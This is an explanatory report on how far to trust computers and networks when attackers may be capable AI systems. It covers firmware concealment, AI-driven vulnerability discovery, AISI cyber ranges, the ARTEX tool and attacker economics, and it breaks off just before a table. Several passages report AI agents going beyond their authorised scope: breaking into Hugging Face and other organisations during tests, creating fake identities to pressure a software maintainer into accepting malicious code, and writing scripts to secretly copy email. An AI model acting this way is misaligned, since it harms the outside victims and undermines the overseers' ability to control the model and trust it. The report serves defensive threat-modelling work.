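# How far to distrust your own computers and networks when the attacker may be a capable AI

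## What does it mean to trust a computer?

Trusting a computer means relying on it to do what its owner expects without having checked that it does. Everyone who uses one does this, because a laptop or phone holds far more hardware and software than any person could inspect. Much of computer security is deciding where that reliance is reasonable and how to limit the harm when it is misplaced. Practitioners made these decisions with human intruders in mind, whose skill was scarce and whose time cost money. AI systems can now do some of that skilled work, which is a reason to revisit them.

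### One visit to a bank's website

Suppose someone opens a bank's page on a laptop, types a password and reads a balance. The laptop's main processor runs every program involved, and it relies partly on microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip that the manufacturer can update. Around it are many smaller processors that run their own built-in software, called firmware. *Do you know what your computer is running?*, a post on internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, lists them in the storage drive, the graphics card, the USB and power controllers and often the keyboard. The keyboard handles the password before any other part does, and the graphics card can read and change everything on the display. Many of these smaller processors accept new firmware from the main processor, so an intruder who controls the laptop for an hour may be able to leave malicious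 firmware in them.

The operating system starts programs and keeps them out of each other's memory. One of those programs is the browser, which fetches the bank's page, decrypts it and draws it. Firefox alone has tens of millions of lines of code. Rescorla's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* (Educated Guesswork, 2024) calculates that reading them at one line a second would take about a year without sleep. The reader would also need expertise that almost nobody has. Professional reviewers do read practically every line that goes into Firefox and Chrome, but both browsers still ship with many flaws that the reviewers missed. Many browser extensions, which are small add-on programs, have permission to read and change whatever page is open. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reviews the source code of some extensions, but Rescorla calls the quality of those reviews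 "somewhat variable".

Outside the laptop, the home router passes the data on to a chain of networks that belong to strangers. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, assumes that an attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, change or forge anything on it. Encryption stops a hostile router from reading the data or altering it unnoticed, but it gives little protection if the party at the other end is an impostor. The browser therefore relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the link between a website's name and its encryption key. If a thief steals that authority's signing key, a hostile router can present a fake page that the browser will accept as the bank's. The user also relies on the bank's own computers, including their chips,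 firmware and operating systems.

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the security of the visit. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term a little more narrowly, as the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. The wider sense is more useful for a laptop owner, because a keyboard can leak the password even though it enforces no policy. Calling a part "trusted" means only that the owner depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

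Encryption can shrink this base. It keeps the router off the list, because a hostile router can still block the visit but cannot read the encrypted password. The remaining base is still large, and even experts have to trust it. Nelhage argues on the blog *Made of Bugs* that a programmer can understand any one layer of such a system as deeply as a task requires, but never every detail of all the layers.

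### How an intruder gets in

A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an outsider can send input to it. (NIST's definition also includes the points where an attacker can try to take data out.) On a laptop, these include every web page and the advertisements in it, every email attachment, the Wi-Fi radio and the USB sockets. The browser handles material from strangers all day and also handles the bank password, so a flaw in it matters more than a flaw in, say, a calculator program.

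In this report, *compromise* means the state in which someone unauthorised can read, change or control a system. One of NIST's definitions instead makes it "a judgment, based on the preponderance of the evidence", that a breach has occurred. That judgment can be wrong. An owner may not suspect that a thief controls their laptop, or may panic and wipe a clean one.

Keeping software up to date closes many of the routes to compromise, but two kinds of attack get past it. One exploits a *zero-day*, a software flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix. The other, a *supply-chain attack*, reaches its victims through software, hardware or updates they already accept. A new version of a program travels from the engineers' laptops to a shared code repository, then to a machine that builds the finished program, then to a delivery network that keeps copies near the users. Several different companies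 may run those stages, and an intruder at any of them can alter what everyone downstream installs. SecurityWeek's list of well-known cases includes SolarWinds, the clean-up tool CCleaner, and the Ukrainian accounting program MeDoc, whose compromise led to the NotPetya attack.

Digital signatures on software help prevent this. A signature shows who issued a program, but not that the issuer is honest or that nobody has broken into its systems. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, describes intruders who break signing systems or misuse accounts with access to them, then send out malicious updates in a trusted vendor's name.

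Nobody can guard against everything on these lists, so practitioners write down a *threat model*, which states what they are protecting, from whom, what abilities the attacker has, and which attacks they leave out. Rescorla and Korver want a threat model to rule some threats explicitly out of scope, because "nearly every security system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker". Their own model leaves out compromised laptops and servers and concentrates on the network between them. Arkko, in a later draft for the same standards community, called that choice increasingly outdated. A bank customer's model might include stolen passwords, malicious advertisements and bad extensions, but exclude a burglar who opens the laptop and swaps a chip, because the customer considers that attack possible but too unlikely to be worth guarding against.

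### Belief, precaution and reaction

When people ask how suspicious they should be of a computer, they may mean any of three things. The first is a *belief* about how likely it is that the machine is compromised right now. The second is a *standing precaution*, a rule about what the machine may never do alone, whatever anyone believes about its current state. The third is a *reaction*, a rule about which signs should start an investigation. These are easy to confuse, and much bad security advice comes from confusing them.

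The bank customer may be 99 per cent sure that the laptop is clean and still reasonably want the bank to ask for confirmation on a separate phone before it pays anyone new. Confirming takes a few seconds, while a compromised laptop could cost the customer their savings. Rescorla and Korver assume that the machines at each end are sound, then point out in the same paragraph that designers can still limit the damage if one of them is not. Companies do the same on a larger scale with the practices called zero trust and assume breach, which a firm can adopt while believing that nobody has broken in.

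Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) describes the habit of mind behind such precautions. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. One of his examples comes from a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered whether someone else could have taken it the same way. She saw the weakness without any evidence of a theft. Some of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study unintended failures, such as those caused by floods and lightning, whereas a thief looks for ways to make a system fail.

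People's reaction to a possible compromise also need not depend on how likely they think it is. Maricopa County in Arizona replaced voting machines that had not been properly secured during an outside audit of its election. Rescorla's explanation is that once a machine has been in a potential attacker's hands, no practical test can clear it, so officials have to treat it as compromised. The county could replace the machines without thinking tampering was likely. Conversely, a family may think an old tablet, years past its last update, is quite probably infected with malware and do nothing because they use it only for recipes. That is sensible as long as nobody logs in to the bank on it and it cannot reach anything important.

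### The AI attacker

An *AI attacker* is an intruder whose skilled work is done by an AI system, whether a person directs the system or it acts outside its instructions. The system is usually an *agent*. As *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains, a wrapper program connects a language model to tools, such as those for reading files or running commands. The model writes a specially formatted request to use a tool, the wrapper carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished. The user may see none of the intermediate steps. If one of the tools can run any command, the agent can do whatever the user could do at the keyboard.

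In the most familiar case, criminals or states use AI as a tool, with the same motives as before and mostly the same likely victims. In October 2026, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, said it had found attackers using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money, and that attacks that once took days now took a few hours, according to Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). Companies that host AI models try to block such uses, but Rescorla judges their controls only modestly effective, and a capable criminal can avoid them altogether by downloading an open model and removing its training to refuse.

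A stranger case is an agent that exceeds the scope its operators authorised. The same CERT-In statement also covered reports from AI providers that their models, while under test, had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* recounts that OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes another episode from that summer, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was given the task of breaking into a simulated network and went on to create fake identities and press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code.

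No person picked these victims, so asking who might hold a grudge against a company or profit from robbing it would not have identified them as likely targets. An agent also doesn't always have to break in, because one installed to manage email already has the access an outside attacker would have to gain. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Rescorla therefore recommends always assuming that the model will misbehave, without accusing it of anything, and limiting the damage it can do.

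The remaining case is a future system far more capable than any human team. Nobody has demonstrated one, but some researchers expect it, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asked in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Russell's question is about human control in general, but a laptop owner faces a narrower but still difficult one: how would anyone know if such a system had got into the machine?

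### An intruder that leaves no sign

Rescorla uses the example of a storage drive to show why a suspect computer is hard to inspect. An owner who suspects a laptop might take out the drive and read its contents on another computer. But the drive contains a small processor, and the intruder may have replaced its firmware. The new firmware can recognise the pattern of requests that a computer makes when it loads its software, and supply the malicious version only then. It supplies innocent files in response to any other pattern, including the owner's inspection, so the owner finds nothing wrong. A specialist could get round this by recording the traffic between drive and processor, or by taking the drive apart and reading the firmware directly, but Rescorla notes that he owns neither a protocol analyser nor an electron microscope. The computer's other small processors present the same problem.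 So does software whose source code the owner has read in full, because Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a back door that appears in no source code.

Rescorla says the average attacker will not overwrite all of these processors, but an owner can hardly regain confidence in a machine after a dedicated and sophisticated attacker has compromised it. If such an attacker has physically held the machine, he advises copying off the data and destroying the device. Less skilled intruders can also go unnoticed. None of the Indian organisations in CERT-In's account detected the agents in their systems, though this may have had more to do with their monitoring than with the agents. Thorough concealment is rare now because it is difficult, but it could become routine with a far more able attacker.

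That would weaken two of the three kinds of suspicion. A clean scan is reassuring only if a compromised machine would be less likely to produce one. If an intruder can make the two look identical, a clean scan should not change the owner's belief. The owner has to estimate the risk based on who might attack the machine and how often such attacks succeed. Reaction fails too, because there are no signs to react to. Precautions work better. The confirmation on the phone still stops a payment that the laptop makes by itself, unless the intruder also controls the phone.

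There is also a limit to how invisible a useful intrusion can be. A thief has to move the money, and the transfer appears in the bank's ledger, on computers that the customer's laptop does not control. A spy who only reads data leaves much less evidence. If we suppose that the intruder also alters the ledger, the phone, and anything else the customer might check, no observation could count for or against the idea and no choice of precaution would make a difference. Rescorla warns against this kind of "security nihilism" about ordinary software, where perfect assurance is also out of reach but partial improvements still help. Whether a laptop owner today needs to worry about the drive's firmware, or only about the password, depends on how much of this ability AI attackers already have.

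## What have AI attackers been shown to do?

By December 2026, AI systems had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, taken over simulated company networks without human help, and helped intruders break into real companies and government systems. The published accounts describe unpatched programs, exposed credentials and overlooked servers. None of the accounts discussed here involves an intruder hiding in a storage drive's firmware, so for now a laptop owner has more reason to worry about their password than about the drive's firmware.

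The evidence comes from tests and real incidents. In a test, researchers can see exactly what the model did, but they choose the target and usually leave out the defenders. In a real intrusion, the AI faces actual defences, but victims seldom publish enough to show how much of the work it did.

### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start fixing important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to.

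For each program, these Anthropic researchers set up a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, containing the program and its source code. They asked the model to find a vulnerability and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration attack. The researchers ran many copies at once and pointed each at a different file so they would not all find the same bug. A final copy read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones.

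The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Years of automated testing and human review had missed this flaw, though Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The model could not build a working attack from another flaw it found, in software that keeps cloud customers apart on shared machines.

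Turning a flaw into an exploit, or working attack, is a separate skill from finding one, and Mythos Preview was far better at it than earlier models. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, but it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed all of these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so they endangered only people who had not updated. But in another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview completely hijacked ten fully patched programs, while the earlier models hijacked none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

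Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders could not check most of its claims because developers had not yet fixed over 99 per cent of the flaws and publishing the details would have helped attackers. But the researchers concentrated on memory errors, which an automatic tool can reliably tell from false alarms. Human contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic estimated that it had found over a thousand more critical flaws, assuming that the remaining reports would hold up equally well.

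Schneier was suspicious of the announcement but accepted its main point. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, he suggests that the limited release suited Anthropic because it lacked the resources for a general release and stood to gain from hinting at its model's powers. He also points out that the model was not unique. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was comparable. A company called Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. If so, withholding Mythos Preview did less to keep this ability from attackers than the announcement implied.

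Even up-to-date computers have always had undiscovered flaws, and models like Mythos Preview make them easier to find. The attacker still has to get the exploit onto the machine, and someone who holds a rare browser flaw may save it for a valuable target. A neglected machine is at greater risk, because Mythos Preview could also start from a flaw that the maker had already fixed and build an attack on everyone who had not installed the fix. The tests are weak evidence of what the model could do to a well-defended network, where hijacking one program is only the first step of a break-in.

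### Taking over a simulated network

AISI measures the later stages with simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a second range that includes industrial equipment and that no model had solved before.

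These networks had no active defenders. The models started with network access and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI then spent five months building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to discover.

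On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. Zero Energy's added security stopped an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, every time, although that model comes close to finishing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

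The models received administrative control of the research section and an objective, but no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, probably less than a human tester would charge for a day.

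Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company in several ways. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login details.

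AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Both can be right, because the models might do better with a larger budget or a human guide, while some targets have security teams that might catch the intruder.

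Many organisations have no such team. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, judging by the security the NCSC usually finds, suspects today's best models may be able to break into a portion of British company networks unaided. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The December result is therefore a direct warning for neglected networks. It also makes the security team more important on a well-defended network, because preventive measures alone did not stop the attack. The test did not include patched home laptops. A patched work laptop matters mainly as a way in, because an intruder who controls it has reached the network where these attacks start.

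These abilities are growing quickly. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long an expert would need to do them, and tracks the length of task that the best models can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The figures are rough because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

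Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the maker's control, trail the best closed models by several months. In 2025 AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks. Haigh now cites a lag of four to six months, though The Decoder reports about seven on The Last Ones. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Open models can also be very cheap to run. The Decoder puts the cost of a long run on one of AISI's ranges at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model.

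### Break-ins that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that intruders had used its Claude Code tool for espionage against about thirty organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few key decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The model's output also contained errors that the operators had to catch, such as supposedly stolen login details that did not work.

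Less than a year later, anyone could download this kind of automation for free. ARTEX, a program published in the summer of 2026, connects a language model of the user's choice to hacking tools and automates most stages of a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports, from an FBI alert of 13 November, that in some cases intruders went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, intruders stole personal data on about 67,000 people. Another attack went through customers of a cloud backup service and gave the intruders a route to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

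The FBI found that most of the attackers' copies of ARTEX it examined used Chinese models, mainly the low-cost DeepSeek Flash family. These attackers could choose easier targets, so they did not need the models that solved Zero Energy. ARTEX is especially effective against systems that get less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that people with minimal technical expertise can use the tool to attack several targets at the same time. ARTEX's developer, who denied any part in the crimes, removed the original in October, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

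WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports a breach of the Canadian system that issues export permits, an attack that forced some of Britain's welfare and pensions services offline, and an attack on the European Commission whose first signs appeared on 22 October. All three governments said the attackers had used AI. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) says the EU's own security team reportedly detected ARTEX in the attack on the Commission. The official statements reveal little about how much the AI did. Canada named no attacker and did not say whether anyone had taken data. It said that many of the techniques and flaws were well known, and that AI let attackers find and use them faster.

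In the days around the FBI's alert that autumn, the United States had a Microsoft 365 outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to air traffic, and problems at several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) notes that officials had linked none of these incidents to ARTEX and had traced several to technical faults.

These intrusions are worst for anyone who runs a neglected system that faces the internet. Skilled intruders used to spend their time on more valuable targets, which gave such systems some protection, but automation removes much of it. The FBI lists organisations as the targets, so the owner of a patched home computer is more likely to suffer indirectly, when a bank or backup provider loses their data. ARTEX's noisy traffic may well set off alarms in a well-defended network, but the FBI warns that its speed leaves little time to respond. An alert that someone reads the next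 morning is too late to stop a three-hour intrusion.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Like the break-in at Hugging Face, the other real intrusions began in tests. Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during tests that people had misconfigured. While AISI was testing Mythos 5, the model pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

AISI says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The alarm came from network monitoring, so it did not depend on the agent's account of itself or on inspecting the machine where it ran. This illustrates the limit on invisibility discussed earlier.

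When AISI looked further, it found the problem in more than one run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 122 runs by seven models between 25 and 28 July. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or about one in twelve. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with them. It ran the December tests on Zero Energy with the internet off.

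In all of these cases, people had asked the models to attack something, and the models went on to systems nobody had authorised them to touch. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about an agent that sorts email, although the email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed suggest that the risk is not limited to hacking tests. The cases matter most to organisations that run such tests, which need to treat their own test machines as a possible source of attacks.

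Even if nobody meant any harm, the victim still has to replace every password and key the agent could have read, and check any software it could have altered. Neglected systems are the easiest for a straying agent to enter, and their owners are the least likely to notice. Patching removes the easy routes, but it did not stop Mythos 5 from targeting the maintainer in AISI's case, because the agent was trying to influence a person, not exploit a flaw in a computer. A well-defended organisation has the best chance of detecting the intrusion, provided it also watches for intruders with no obvious reason to target it.

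### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Software maintainers can use the same AI models as intruders to find flaws in their programs. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. In his May essay, Schneier expects the near future to be more dangerous but the long term to favour defenders. He argues that as AI systems get better at writing and checking code, developers will routinely remove flaws before a program ships, leaving fewer for attackers to find.

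Anthropic predicts much the same. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would mainly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a basic tool of defence. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer only reports a crash, which someone with rare skills then has to turn into an attack. Mythos Preview can do both, which removes an obstacle that used to slow attackers down. Anthropic also has an interest in the hopeful forecast, since it sells the models.

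There is some independent evidence that AI models can help defenders. AISI spent two weeks using a range of advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real ones. This matters because patching software does not correct configuration mistakes.

The disagreement is mostly about what happens after someone finds a flaw. An attacker can use a working exploit immediately, while a defender has to confirm the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, send it out and wait for people to install it. Schneier thinks that finding and exploiting flaws is easier than finding and fixing them. Anthropic's experience in April supports his view. The model reported potential flaws much faster than human reviewers could check them or maintainers could act on them, and developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of them.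 AI may also help defenders fix flaws faster, which would narrow the gap.

Better defence elsewhere will not protect software that nobody patches, and can even make it less safe. Some devices cannot accept updates, some makers have gone out of business or dropped old products, and many owners ignore the updates they are offered. A careful reader can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and a model can use that information to attack every copy that still lacks the fix. One reader of Schneier's essay proposed that vendors issue a final patch for unsupported systems, or that the law force such systems to shut down. The NCSC advises organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that someone may already have compromised it.

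Criminals are already using free tools and cheap models to break into real organisations, which is strong evidence that the near term will be dangerous. The long-term advantage for defenders is still a forecast. It is most believable for products like browsers, whose makers can afford to search their own code with the best models and can send a fix to most users within days. A home router whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago does not benefit, and each new model makes the router's old flaws easier to exploit.

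## Which attackers should a threat model include?

Every threat model deliberately leaves out some attacks. The owner of an ordinary computer could once leave out many, because most intruders wanted money and an ordinary computer was not worth much of a skilled person's time. AI makes skilled work cheaper, so owners need to reconsider some of those decisions.

### A threat model for a small firm

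To see how an owner draws one up, take an imaginary firm of eight people that runs the payroll for sixty local businesses.

Money is the obvious thing to protect, since the firm can send payments from its clients' accounts. It also holds the salaries, home addresses and bank details of perhaps a thousand employees. Clients act on the firm's emails, so a thief who controlled its email account could tell sixty businesses to pay into a new bank account. The firm needs its files at the end of each month, when wages are due, so an attacker could do real damage by locking it out for just a day then.

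Criminals are the most likely to want any of this. A dismissed employee may hold a grudge and still know a password. One client makes parts for a weapons manufacturer, so a foreign intelligence service might want to know who works there. The firm should also list AI agents that stray outside a test, though they would have no particular reason to target payroll.

Next the firm writes down what each of these attackers can do. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes one attacker as a capable cybercrime group that could write its own malware but has fewer resources than a state. The group can run the best language models, is short of money and staff time, and wants to maximize profit. This description implies that the group will not have someone spend a month on one payroll firm.

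Finally, the firm lists what it will ignore, with a reason for each item. It might leave out malicious firmware in a storage drive, a zero-day in a fully updated phone, a break-in through the little-used web portal where clients upload timesheets, and a fraudulent email researched and written for one particular bookkeeper. Its reason in each case is that anyone with the skill and patience to do this could go after richer victims. That reason depends on the economics of crime, so it can stop being true even if nothing changes on the firm's computers.

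### Mossad or not Mossad

*This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014), a comic column by a Microsoft researcher, offers a much shorter threat model, in which the attacker is either the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or somebody else. It argues that no defence will stop the Mossad, because an agency that badly wants the data will bypass the encryption. Mickens jokes that it would replace the owner's phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. A good password and ignoring dubious emails will probably be enough against anyone else.

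The serious complaint behind Mickens's joke was that security researchers spent too much effort on exotic attacks that threaten almost nobody, while ordinary people still had no easy way to make strong passwords they could remember. The payroll firm would make the same mistake if it worried about drive firmware while a former employee's account still worked. The split also lets an owner leave some attacks out, which is useful to anyone who has read a long list of them.

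But Mickens's threat model could easily lead readers to conclude that there is no point in resisting any skilled attacker, since his suggested defences against the Mossad include "magical amulets". Many real intruders are far more skilled than a spammer but far less determined than the Mossad. The criminals who used ARTEX, the free AI hacking tool, got in through forgotten servers. A strong password would not have kept them out, but taking those servers offline would have. AI is enlarging this middle group, because petty criminals can now rent skills that used to take years to learn. An owner who treats all of these attackers as the Mossad will give up on defences that still work.

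### Five levels of attacker

The research organisation RAND (2024) filled in the middle with a five-level scale in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report is about preventing the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, but the scale is useful for other valuable data. It grades operations by their resources and skill:

1. amateur attempts
2. opportunistic efforts by professionals
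3. crime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions

Each of the five attacker levels includes all the abilities of the levels below it. Each also has a matching security level, so a system at security level 3 should withstand an attacker at level 3.

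To decide which defences belong at each security level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It interviewed 32 experts and used their estimates to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each level of attacker. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three lower levels of attacker but feasible for one or both of the upper two. An organisation that aims for security level 3 can therefore leave those eight out of its threat model and cite the scores as its reason.

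The scores are more reliable at the bottom of the scale than at the top. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do and disagreed more about states, whose operations often stay secret for years. RAND also warns against judging states by the full price of an attack. Developing a way to take over the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one can use it on another victim for much less.

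RAND made these estimates in 2024, before Mythos Preview, and expected some of them to change substantially. RAND's levels describe an operation's abilities, so a criminal group that starts using a model like Mythos Preview may move up the scale without hiring anyone.

RAND's score is also the chance that a single operation succeeds, and a victim who faces many operations is at greater risk. If each attempt on the payroll firm had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, one attempt a year would pose little risk, but a hundred would give about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, since the same defence can stop all of them and attackers learn from their failures. Still, the firm needs to know how many attackers will try, as well as how capable they are.

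### Why most people escape most attacks

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Herley points out that the traditional threat model cannot be true of everyone. In that model, one user, Alice, faces one attacker, Mallory, who keeps going until he succeeds or runs out of attacks, so Alice has to block every attack. About two billion people used the internet when Herley wrote, and they would have outnumbered even two million attackers by a thousand to one. Most users ignored most security advice and came to no regular harm.

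An attack can work very well on one chosen person and still lose money when used on many. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Some people protect a bank account with nothing stronger, so a thief who knows the name can occasionally get in. But finding out the names of a million strangers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

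The important difference between *scalable* and *targeted* attacks is how their cost grows with the number of victims. A scalable attack, such as spam or a computer worm, costs very little more when it reaches twice as many people, whereas a targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim, so its cost doubles. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. An attacker who spent that amount on an hour of minimum-wage work per victim would reach 386 people, and the spammer reached about 900,000 times as many.

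Personal attention makes an attack more likely to succeed. Herley cites an experiment in which 72 per cent of people fell for personalised phishing emails and 16 per cent for generic ones. But a success rate 4.5 times as high doesn't make up for reaching so many fewer people. The targeted attacker has to earn much more from each victim, and so must choose people with unusually large amounts to steal. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 per cent. The rest are fairly safe from targeted attacks, even if their passwords are poor, because attacking them would lower the attacker's average return.

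The attacker must also be able to recognise good victims. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and that the attacker profits only if at least one attempt in 20 succeeds. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a visible sign, such as a job or a postcode, that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else (the required success rate, 1/20, divided by the density of worthwhile victims, 1/10,000). Mammograms, which have been developed over decades using a vast number of known cases, are positive only roughly 14 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who do not. Thieves have no test that good, so they never find most of the people they could profitably rob.

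Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls an attacker's wasted attempts false positives. In an email scam, they can take up a lot of time. Sending the first message to millions of people takes almost no effort, but a person then has to correspond with everyone who replies, including the many who will never pay.

A language model could handle that correspondence, which would make each wasted attempt cheaper. The attacker could then still profit with more failures per success, and would not need to pick victims as reliably. Some people who were previously unprofitable to attack would also become profitable, so profitable victims would be more common. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's article, estimates that making profitable victims ten times rarer generally hurts the attacker more than tenfold. By the same reasoning, making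 them ten times more common would help the attacker more than tenfold.

Attacks are profitable only if the average gain per attempt, counting failures, exceeds the average cost. That cost includes turning access into money, which Herley thought was the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief needs a money mule, who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method that nobody can reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices, so thieves run short of mules long before passwords. Herley mentions reports that stolen bank logins sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account.

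### What happens when an attempt costs $5

When each attempt costs less, a thief can profit from attacking less valuable victims. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of attempts succeed. If each attempt costs $200, the thief spends an average of $20,000 per success, so a victim has to be worth at least that much. If an AI system cuts the cost of an attempt to $5, the minimum falls to $500. The table applies this calculation to four victims.

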